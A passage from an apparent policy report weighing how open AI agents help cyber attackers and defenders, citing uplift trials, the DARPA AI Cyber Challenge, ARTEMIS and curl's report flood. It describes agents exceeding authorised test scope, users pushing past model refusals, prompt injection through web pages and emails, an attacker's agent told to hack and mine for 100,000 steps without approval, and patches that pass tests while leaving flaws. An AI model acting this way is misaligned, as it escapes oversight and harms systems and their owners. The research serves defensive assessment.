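The evidence that skill matters less is stronger than the evidence that orchestration matters more. Guru and colleagues classified behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. It has no entry for autonomous orchestration, so they could not count it across the 832 accounts, and much of their argument relies on GTG-1002. The best marker they could count was lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

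Another of their results does not fit the conclusion well. Users who had only the chat interface had about the same risk scores as those with agentic coding tools, although one would expect an agent to make orchestration easier. About 80% of all the users misused Claude Code, so having an agent no longer distinguishes one user from another. They may differ instead in what they build around it.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so an account can score highly without any known victim. Because every account in the study used Claude, the data can't show what the same people would have achieved without it.

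### Trials of people with and without AI

Controlled trials can compare people with and without access to AI, a comparison that misuse records lack. AISI commissioned the largest trial of novices from the research organisation RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants with different levels of skill attempted three complete attack chains, in which each step builds on the one before.

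AI access made little measurable difference. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical backgrounds. However, the estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the models helped them start more than finish. Novices who did complete a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, though this could also be due to chance.

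In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues found a small but clearer effect with AI models from mid-2025. 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks, using either AI-written code or only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better in seven of the eight tasks. An analysis that treated each task as a separate experiment also found a benefit, but it wasn't statistically significant. Weaker performers benefited most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers.

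In both studies, people still did much of the work that agents have since taken over. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the RAND challenges to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Human participants had been given eight hours. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck.

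The researchers didn't repeat the trial with novices. They also changed both the model and the framework, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, it makes RAND's original finding a poor guide to what a beginner can do now. It also shows how quickly the baseline can change. Someone who compared an open framework in April 2026 with the chatbots of 2025 would have found a huge uplift, but the same framework might have added nothing over Claude Code, which anyone could already buy.

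A later experiment tested people using an agent. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 testers, matched them in pairs mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The others had standard hacking tools but no language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. The researchers also ran the same agent once on its own. They scored each finding from 1 to 8 points for severity.

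| Result | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found flaws on the internal network | 3 of 20 testers | 13 of 20 testers | No |
| Actions outside the authorised scope | 8 in total | 505 in total | 73 |

The share of testers who found flaws on the internal network rose from 15% to 65%, a far larger uplift than any in the RAND trial. The agent found more flaws than the average tester but never got past the outer part of the network, so people still added something by choosing which routes to pursue. The AI cost roughly $7.50 per tester, about 5% of each tester's pay. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone who worked without the AI.

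Testers with AI also strayed outside the authorised scope far more often, although four of them accounted for 87% of those actions. This is a serious problem for professional testers but not for criminals, who have no authorised scope to begin with.

Studies disagree about who gains most. Novices and weaker performers seemed to benefit more in the trials by Aguirre and colleagues and by Che and colleagues. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in a three-day competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used agents, experienced teams gained a lot from agents while less-skilled teams did worse with them. The competition wasn't a randomised trial, so the teams that used agents may have differed from the others in other ways.

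These tools may help beginners even if expertise still matters. AI can get a beginner through the first steps, but an experienced person is better at noticing when an agent has gone wrong. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that CAI, an open-source agent framework for security work, helped a newcomer to hacking contests think strategically early on. The study is weak evidence about beginners in general because it followed only one person, who was already a skilled IT professional.

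### What incident reports can't show

Real attacks have no control group, so it is hard to tell how much a tool contributed. The Cairn attackers got into ten organisations, mostly through familiar weaknesses. Without Cairn, someone with an ordinary scanner might have broken into several of them the same month, or nobody might have tried. The attackers' logs record how they got in, but not what would have happened otherwise.

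A rising number of incidents involving these tools doesn't show that they help attackers do more. If criminals who used Metasploit last year switch to ARTEX this year, the number of ARTEX attacks will rise even if the number of victims stays the same. A better measure would be the total number of break-ins by any method, or one group's record before and after it adopted a framework. CrowdStrike might be able to make the second comparison for Vapor Panda, which was active for five years before it used ARTEX. Even then, any change might be due to extra staff or new orders that the group received at about the same time.

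Incident reports can also understate uplift. According to Sophos, AI assistance often leaves no trace in a victim's records. Sophos could document the malware operation in May only because the attacker had left the development system on a device it could examine. Investigators therefore probably classify some AI-assisted intrusions as ordinary. If researchers included those intrusions in a comparison group of attacks without AI, AI would appear to make less difference than it does.

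### Uplift from AI and uplift from openness

In the example at the start, the chance of success was 5% with web search and Metasploit, 18% with a closed agent, and 20% with the open framework. Of the 15-point increase, 13 points are uplift from AI and only 2 are uplift from openness.

No trial described here measures how much attackers gain from using a model that seldom refuses. Aguirre and colleagues and Che and colleagues compared people who had AI help with people who had none. Yu and colleagues used an open-weight model, partly because it rarely interrupted the work for safety reasons, but their comparison group also had no AI. Their 50-point result therefore combines the effect of having an agent with any gain from using a model that seldom refuses.

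A trial could distinguish the uplift from openness from that of AI in general by comparing three groups of novices. One group would work without AI, one would use a closed agent with its normal safeguards and account monitoring, and one would use an open framework with open weights. The difference in results between the two AI groups would be the uplift from openness. A fourth group could use the open framework with a closed model, which would show whether the code or the weights mattered more.

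For now, the best evidence about how much open weights help attackers comes from what happens when closed models refuse. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups to get past it, so refusals slowed people down even when they didn't stop them. Refusals hindered the BOSSAI operator more, because the open-weight models that kept that campaign going were weaker. The person who breached 14 companies met so few refusals that open weights would hardly have helped.

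Openness therefore helps attackers most when closed models block them. If Anthropic and OpenAI tighten their safeguards, open models will add more to what attackers could otherwise do, even if the open models themselves don't change. The OALABS researchers oppose broader refusals for a related reason. They expect these to hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to older or less restrictive models.

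The baseline also includes every open model already available. On Moonshot's hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro added nothing to what DeepSeek V4.1-Flash could already do, but it was far ahead of Kimi K3, released three months earlier. When releases are judged one at a time, each can add little to the one before, even though the series leaves attackers with far more capable models than they had at the start.

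## What do defenders gain from open agents, and what does adopting them cost?

Defenders can use the same improved open models as attackers. The hospital's two-person team can use them to inspect confidential software without sending anything to an outside company. Open systems have found hundreds of flaws in widely used programs. A person still has to check each finding and repair the software, and an intruder can get in through a badly secured agent.

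### What a download offers that a service may not

A free framework with open weights has four possible advantages for a defender: it can cost less, it can run on a confidential or disconnected network, its users can inspect and change it, and it seldom refuses legitimate security work. Refusals matter because some closed agents turn down authorised tests, as Claude Code did when Lin and colleagues tried it at a university. Developers of closed models offer vetted defenders special access, but defenders have to apply for it and keep to the developer's terms.

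Confidentiality is the clearest advantage. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* points out that a laboratory is unlikely to want to send source code with an unpatched flaw to a third party. The researchers tested twelve versions of the Qwen open-weight models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. The agent, which had no internet connection, received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw. It had up to two hours to write an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

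Each model tried each of ten flaws three times. The best versions succeeded in 21 of 30 runs and the smallest in 14. A 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 14 gigabytes succeeded in 19, so a good home graphics card could hold a useful model. But the task resembles confirming a bug report more than finding a new flaw. In nearly all the runs the researchers examined, including the failures, the model identified the right part of the code, but the failed runs broke down when it had to produce a working input.

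A free model can still be expensive to use. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that open weights replace a provider's fees with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance and checking. It recommends comparing options by the total cost of reaching the same quality of result. For example, if a person earning $60 an hour needs two hours to check each possible flaw, checking adds $120 per possible flaw to the total.

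| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Model charges | $20 | $600 |
| Possible flaws reported | 60 | 12 |
| Real flaws among them | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of checking | $7,200 | $1,440 |
| Total cost per real flaw | $1,203 | $340 |

Each real flaw costs more than three times as much to find with the cheap model. The model could still save money in a narrower role, such as filtering code before a stronger model analyzes it. *HoF-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which small open models reproduced much of the published analysis of flaws that leading models had found. However, someone had already isolated the relevant code for the small models, which is much of the work of finding flaws in a large program.

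### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automated defence was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstruct the final from the teams' code and the organisers' records. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and its system ran for about 143 hours.

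The organisers planted 63 flaws in programs such as curl, which transfers data over networks, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that models couldn't recall them from training. A typical system worked through the following steps:

1. It built the program with added checks that turn hidden memory errors into visible crashes.
2. It ran fuzzers, conventional tools that feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks. Language models helped by reading the code and writing scripts that generated inputs in the right format.
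3. When an input caused a crash, the system saved it as proof of the flaw.
4. A model looked for the cause and wrote a patch. The system rebuilt the program, tried the crashing input again and usually ran the project's own tests.
5. It removed duplicates and submitted the results.

A patch earned up to six points, and a proof earned up to two. Mistakes lowered the score because a wrong report wastes a developer's time.

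DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. The announcement gives the patch rate as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

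Language models contributed most where fuzzing, which makes random changes to a program's input, rarely exposes a flaw. In a later laboratory run, Zhang and colleagues found that fuzzing alone could expose 34 of the 63 flaws. The competing systems found 22 that fuzzing alone couldn't. Triggering some of these required a valid PDF or spreadsheet file, and others lay behind a compression step or a text-matching rule. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system also had information about which lines of code had recently changed, which narrowed the search.

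Reliability mattered as much as skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Two of the leading systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark had filled their disks with about a terabyte of files. A hospital that downloads one of these systems would have to handle such failures itself.

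DARPA put the cost at about $152 per competition task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof of a flaw or a correct judgement on somebody else's report. Total spending was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched. A single user would pay far more than $152 to fix a flaw, but less than $8,300, because that figure includes the spending of seven teams working on the same flaws.

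The competition is also much better evidence for open frameworks than for open weights. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest to Google and xAI. One team fine-tuned Llama, an open-weight model, for the supporting task of retrieving relevant code.

### From the competition to real software

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that a paid security team reproduced 27 issues. The counts probably differ because people made them at different stages of checking. Some of the 27 weren't security problems. Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect any kind of error when they process a document, so an input that only causes an error doesn't count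 as a vulnerability.

All seven teams released their code, but at first hardly anyone else could use it. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year later. Every system depended on the competition's cloud environment, which no longer existed. Team Atlanta's needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 terabytes of storage. The systems were also hard to take apart, so nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent.

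Chin and colleagues built a common platform that runs these tools on a local machine and caps their spending. Open code made the repair possible, but it took specialists, several of whom had worked on the winning system. After they moved Team Atlanta's system to the platform, the system found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them severe. The platform accepts any of the more than 1,000 open-source projects already set up for Google's free fuzzing service.

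DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for teams that fixed flaws in important software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, by the time the scheme ended in March 2026. Woeste gives later results for individual teams:

| Team | Flaws found | Confirmed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | Maintainers confirmed 43, and 36 have patches |
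| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | Nine fixed, eight more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in or around the Linux kernel, ten in other programs | – |

These figures may overlap with DARPA's 83. The counts of confirmed flaws deserve the most weight, because maintainers have no reason to exaggerate how many flaws their software has.

Operators of hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. A researcher at Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with fewer than five such organisations. Some didn't understand how the system would work on their networks, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with a US health department project that looks for flaws in medical devices. But manufacturers usually supply a device's software only in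 machine-readable form, so Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system.

Members of the teams also told Cybersecurity Dive that their tools cost much less than services from Anthropic or OpenAI, which could cost $50,000 or more for a large program. The teams have an interest in that comparison, and anyone who runs a closed model in an open framework still pays for the model.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

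ARTEMIS, the open framework that Lin and colleagues released in December 2025, searched a live university network for weaknesses, whereas the AI Cyber Challenge tested source code. It competed against ten security professionals, each paid $2,000 for at least ten hours' work, and six other combinations of agent and model. All had the same access as an ordinary student. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers scored only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's 16-hour runs. One ARTEMIS configuration beat nine of the ten professionals and came second overall, with nine valid findings and 95.2 points for severity and difficulty. The best professional scored 111.4. This configuration used several closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and cost $59 an hour, close to the study's $60 figure for a professional. Another configuration, which used only GPT-5 and cost $18 an hour, scored 53.2,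 better than half of the professionals. Short accounts of the study can easily confuse this cheaper configuration with the one that came second.

ARTEMIS and the professionals missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over Windows machines through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS couldn't operate the page's graphical interface, so it reported some minor faults in the page and moved on. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers wouldn't load its outdated login page. ARTEMIS worked from the command line, so the browser restriction didn't stop it.

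One of its false alarms shows why a person has to check the findings. The server returned the standard success code, so the agent reported that it had logged in with a default password. In fact, the server had sent it back to the login page.

In a follow-up, the researchers gave the cheaper configuration hints about four flaws it had missed. It then found each of them at least once, so the main difficulty was finding the right place to look. This suggests that staff who know the network can help such an agent by pointing it at the systems most likely to have problems.

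The ten professionals found 49 different flaws, but none found more than 13, and most flaws were found by only one or two people. A single test by a person or an agent therefore misses many flaws, and adding a cheap agent to a human test may be more useful than replacing the human. Each configuration was run only once, on one network, so the study can't show how often ARTEMIS would repeat its result.

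### Open models on closed software

Much of a hospital's software is commercial, and the hospital cannot inspect its source code. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find flaws in such software, using twelve core components of Windows. They gave each agent a disassembler, which translates machine code into something more readable, and a debugger for watching the system crash. The agents received no hints about where a flaw might be. An automated judge reran every reported crash on fresh machines and removed duplicates.

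Seven models in three agent frameworks found flaws in all twelve components. Of these flaws, 146 were previously unknown and still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. The three open-weight models each found between 13 and 19 flaws, while the leading closed models found between 25 and 116. The gap is wider than might be expected from open-weight models' lag of a few months on general tests.

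Open models did better on price, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest cost per flaw of all the models. The researchers estimated that its findings would earn $68,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, compared with $57,500 for Grok 4.7, a closed model that cost twenty times as much to run.

However, a larger budget doesn't necessarily close the gap. In the last third of its budget, GPT-6 Sol found 43 new flaws, while DeepSeek found two. A defender with little money can use a cheap model for the flaws it finds quickly, but may need a stronger model for the rest.

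Without the disassembler, GPT-6 Sol found 67% fewer flaws. It found about a fifth more with commercial disassemblers than with Ghidra, which is free, so a team with free tools could still do most of the work. The experiment's 204 searches cost $53,500 in model charges, or about $260 each, not including the time of the specialists who built the test system.

The hospital can't repair Windows itself. It can report a flaw to Microsoft and, while it waits for a fix, switch off the affected feature or isolate the machine.

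### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

When a hospital does have the source code, an agent can also write the patch. But a patch can stop the crash without removing the flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 213 patching tasks from 32 real projects. It tested eleven agents, including the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, with increasingly strict checks.

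| Check on the patch | Pass rate of the best three agents |
|---|---|
| The original crashing input no longer works | Over 97% |
| Related crashing inputs no longer work either | 75–82% |
| The program also still behaves correctly | Roughly half |

In one example, from a small version of the Ruby programming language, a component that prepares programs to run had packed data in the wrong form, and a second component crashed when it read that data. The agent stopped the reported crash by adding a check to the second component. But the first component still packed the data wrongly, so other parts of the program could still crash, and some inputs now gave wrong answers without any warning. In software that handles test results or drug doses, a silent error could be worse than a crash.

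Agents tend to make repairs where the crash appears. They also remember old repairs. On an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the ones human developers had published, so success on known flaws is weaker evidence that agents can repair new ones. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by moving old flaws into newer versions of the software and altering the surrounding code.

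Two other reviews also found that automated checks let many bad patches through. Zhang and colleagues found that 16% to 21% of patches from the two highest-scoring teams in the AI Cyber Challenge were wrong. When they tried simpler agents, including Claude Code, on the same flaws, experts rejected 38% to 46% of the patches that had passed every automated test. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports a manual review of 630 machine-written patches, of which 20% to 40% were wrong. Combining several systems and choosing the most promising patch reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

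### What the reports do to maintainers

Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, also have to read all the reports, and anyone with an agent can now send them a long, technical description of a possible flaw. The curl project has recorded the effect in unusual detail. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that curl has billions of installations.

At first the reports were mostly rubbish. According to LWN, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning them didn't work because they could open new accounts. ITPro (2026) reported in January that curl had received seven submissions in 16 hours and 20 since the start of the year. None of the 20 described a real vulnerability. At the end of the month, curl stopped paying for reports to remove the incentive to submit bad ones.

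Then the reports improved, which created a harder problem. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg says that by May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and their quality was higher than ever. People had urged Stenberg to ignore machine-written reports, but Stenberg (2026) replies in *ignore the slop* that they are now "typically accurate and correct" and that ignoring real flaws would leave users exposed.

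In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October, Stenberg (2026) estimates that even an accurate report takes hours or days to understand and to classify as a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. The fix is usually quick, but reports rarely include one. Projects also receive duplicate reports of the same flaw from people running the same tools.

That month curl received about ten new reports a day for a time, according to Stenberg's weekly message of 24 October 2026. If each took four hours, they would occupy five people full time. The project had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. It had also limited each contributor to two open code changes, partly because some people were submitting changes they didn't seem to understand.

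Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this lets outsiders help assess the reports, and that the main maintainers are close to their limit. Attackers can read the reports too, but the project accepted that risk for minor flaws and still handles serious ones privately.

Ten days later, curl received 45 possible vulnerabilities in one email. They came from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, which curl had chosen to join. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of them as low severity and one as medium. Each came with a way to reproduce it, and many came with a suggested patch. The service is closed, so open agents are not the only source of the flood of reports. The email also shows a better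 way to report flaws, because maintainers who receive proof and a patch have less work to do.

The curl team has experts who can judge a report, but a small clinic may have nobody who could install an agent, let alone judge its findings. The clinic can still benefit when somebody else runs one. If FuzzingBrain's developers find a flaw in a common open-source component and the maintainers fix it, every clinic whose supplier installs the new version is safer. Organisations without security staff probably benefit more from such fixes than from being able to download an agent for free, although this depends on maintainers having time to fix the flaw and suppliers passing on the new version.

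### An agent with too much access

An organisation that runs its own agent has a new system to protect. For example, the self-hosted personal assistant OpenClaw is useful because it can access files, the command line and the web, but anyone who takes control of it gets that access as well.

An attacker may not need to break in. An agent adds whatever it reads to the text it sends to the model, so a web page or an email can contain instructions that the model treats as coming from the agent's owner. This does little harm if the agent can only read public security notices, but it could expose the whole network if the agent holds an administrator's password and can run commands without approval.

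Agents can also cause trouble without any attacker. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, an agent working alone strayed outside the authorised scope far more often than all the testers without AI combined. Such actions are harmless on a practice network, but in a hospital one of them might interrupt a machine that a patient depends on.

Carelessness adds to the risk. Some of the exposed ARTEX consoles presumably belonged to people testing their own networks. A stranger who found one could have read the weaknesses the agent had discovered or directed the agent at new targets.

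### Poisoned add-ons and unpatched frameworks

People extend agents with "skills", small packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. Anyone can publish one, and some are malicious. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public collections. During the first half of 2026, the number that ESET blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to more than 3,000. About 25,000 others looked suspicious.

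Malicious skills therefore make up about one in 300 of those examined, though the count doesn't show how often people install them. Security teams have a particular reason to be careful. One set of tools offered legitimate features for simulating attacks, but it could also steal passwords and give itself lasting, highly privileged access. A security tester might not notice, because attack-simulation software is supposed to look for passwords.

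Copies of a withdrawn project carry a similar risk. ARTEX's developer removed the original, so anyone who wants it has to trust a stranger's copy. Users can inspect the code, but a two-person team is unlikely to read all of it.

Frameworks also have ordinary security flaws. Attackers tried to exploit one in PraisonAI, an open framework for running teams of agents, soon after it was disclosed. A company that sells a hosted agent can patch it for every customer at once, but people who run their own have to notice the announcement and install the update. A hospital that already struggles to keep its software up to date would have one more program to maintain.

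### Hijacked models

A privately run model is worth stealing even if it holds no secrets, because running a model costs money. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that in summer 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. An attacker's agent connected to the decoy and sent it the agent's complete instructions.

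The instructions told the model to look for new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The stolen model would plan the attack while its owner paid for the computing, and the attacker would stay anonymous and avoid having an account closed.

If each step sent 20,000 tokens to the model, 100,000 steps would use two billion tokens. That would cost roughly $920 at the rate AISI paid for GLM-5.2 in its tests, and a more expensive model could cost much more. A hospital running a model on its own server would get no such bill, but its own work would slow down.

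The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for exposed models or trying stolen access keys. This is good evidence that attackers search for open models all the time, but it doesn't show how many real owners have lost control of one. Their targets included model servers that were open by default and test systems set up in a hurry, so a password and a firewall would stop many of these attacks.

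### When adoption is worth the risk

The hospital can add these risks to its earlier calculation, in which an audit worth $10,000 cost $3,200 with an agent doing the testing, for a gain of $6,800. If a serious break-in would cost $1,000,000, that gain disappears when adopting the agent raises the chance of a break-in by 0.68 percentage points. If the agent is only half as likely as a consultant to prevent a break-in, an increase of 0.18 points is enough to eliminate the gain.

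How the hospital runs the agent therefore matters more than whether the software is free. For a one-off audit, it could install the agent on a separate machine, give it a temporary account with limited access, keep it off the public internet and delete it afterwards. An assistant that runs all year with an administrator's password and a dozen unchecked skills could easily add more risk than the audit removes. The safer setup takes more staff time, and a two-person team has little to spare.

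## Do attackers or defenders gain more?

By December 2026, attackers had probably gained more from open agents than defenders had. An attacker can use a new framework the day it appears, while a hospital, for example, has to check each reported flaw, wait for a patch and install it without interrupting care. Defenders could gain more in the long run, but only if they fix flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

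### When more searching helps attackers, and when it helps defenders

The offence-defence balance is the ease of attacking compared with the ease of defending. It can shift even when both sides get the same tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* with a model of the search for software flaws.

A program contains a fixed number of flaws, N. Attackers find A of them. Defenders, meaning everyone with an interest in patching the program, find D. Both sides search at random. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders have missed it, so the expected number of usable flaws, S, is

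S = A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side has found everything. The table applies this to a program with ten flaws. The last column extends the model to defenders who patch only 40% of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders patch all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders patch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
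| 7 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.0 |

In the middle column, searching helps attackers at first. When each side has found only a few flaws, they are probably different ones, so attackers can exploit flaws that defenders haven't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, few remain for attackers to find alone, which is called defensive saturation. Similarly, an invader can walk around half a border wall but not a complete one.

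Some important software seems to be far from running out of flaws to find. In the Windows experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol found 43 new flaws in the last third of its budget.

Open tools could bring saturation closer by leading attackers and defenders to the same flaws. If both find the same five, attackers have no usable flaws instead of 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools might produce more overlap than people do, though they consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. The duplicate reports that curl receives from people running the same tools are consistent with more overlap. But the overlap protects users only if defenders run the tool and install the patch before an attacker exploits the flaw.

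### Where the model breaks down

The model leaves out new flaws, but software makers add them with every release. If a new version contains ten new flaws, that part of the program returns to the top of the table. Coding agents speed up this cycle, and War on the Rocks warns that AI-assisted coding will sometimes produce insecure code. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they discover flaws faster than new ones appear.

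The model also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. That assumption is wrong for an old scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. In the last column of the table, more searching by both sides always helps the attackers. The number of usable flaws eventually falls only if defenders patch more than half of what they find.

The model leaves out many attacks. The Cairn operators relied mostly on weak passwords and old, published vulnerabilities, so finding every unknown flaw in a program would not have stopped them.

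Broader studies give less clear-cut answers. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might change each. Lohn lists 44 likely effects and concludes that no single answer covers them all. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, from CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Lohn works, adds that defenders can take steps to improve their odds.

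Caleb Withers, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), found that AI had historically helped defenders, who used it to scale up their response to new threats. Withers warned that more autonomous systems could shift the advantage to attackers, who had been held back by the time their human operators needed. The Vapor Panda campaign, in which one controller attacked targets in at least 14 countries, fits that warning.

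In 2026, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicted short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, the same order as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The model can't be used to date the shift, because the shift depends on how much effort each side puts in rather than on time.

### One way in, and slow repairs

An attacker needs only one way in. Suppose an organisation has 50 systems on the internet, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a weakness that an agent can exploit. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200 systems, it is 87%.

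Human attackers seldom had time to check every system. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says this used to protect obscure organisations (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*). Agents have time to examine forgotten web addresses, old versions of a site and the history of its code. The FBI adds that agents quickly combine several minor configuration errors to gain administrative control. A security team that fixes flaws in order of severity might leave all of those errors until last.

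Defenders' odds improve once the intruder is inside and has to get through several steps unnoticed. If defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each of five steps, they will notice at least one 67% of the time, but they still have to act before the last step.

Defenders can also test their own network before attackers do, and they should know it better. Hints about where to look helped ARTEMIS find flaws it had missed at the university. However, the FBI reminds organisations to list their supplier portals, old services and applications built by different departments, which suggests that many don't know everything they are running and so can't test all of it.

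Patching is slow, so finding a flaw can cause disruption before it improves security. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that European governments took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in the programming language PHP. The public temporarily lost those services even though researchers, not criminals, had found the flaws.

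### Noisy but fast

Automated attacks are often easy to notice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the tools are faster but less stealthy. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that autonomous attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity. But he added that thieves may only need to take something valuable before defenders stop them. State-backed hackers could also disrupt a critical system before anyone intervenes.

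Setting off alarms is a bigger problem for a spy who hopes to stay in a network for years than for a thief who needs one evening. An alarm hinders the thief only if someone responds to it.

Fewer specialists are free to respond. Hultquist said in November that incident response firms, which investigate break-ins and remove intruders, were at capacity worldwide and that some were turning cases away. Most of the 16 response, technology and insurance firms surveyed by Reuters reported far more breaches in October, and many of them put the rise at 30% to 100%. On 29 October, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year, according to Claims Journal.

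Among the other firms in the survey, Sophos and Huntress saw no rise in incidents compared with the previous October, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents, but the number of severe ones stayed level. The survey is therefore stronger evidence for a rise in responders' workload than for a rise in serious break-ins, and it can't show how many of the incidents involved open agents.

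Attackers run short of people too. When one of the companies that Sygnia had turned away tried to pay its ransom, the criminals said they were too busy and asked it to wait. They were presumably not using agents to negotiate.

### Three hours against eight

The FBI's figure of under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access lets us estimate how fast a defender must be. Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, notes that the bureau didn't say in its latest announcement how common such fast attacks are. Canadian officials have also dealt with some attacks this fast, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

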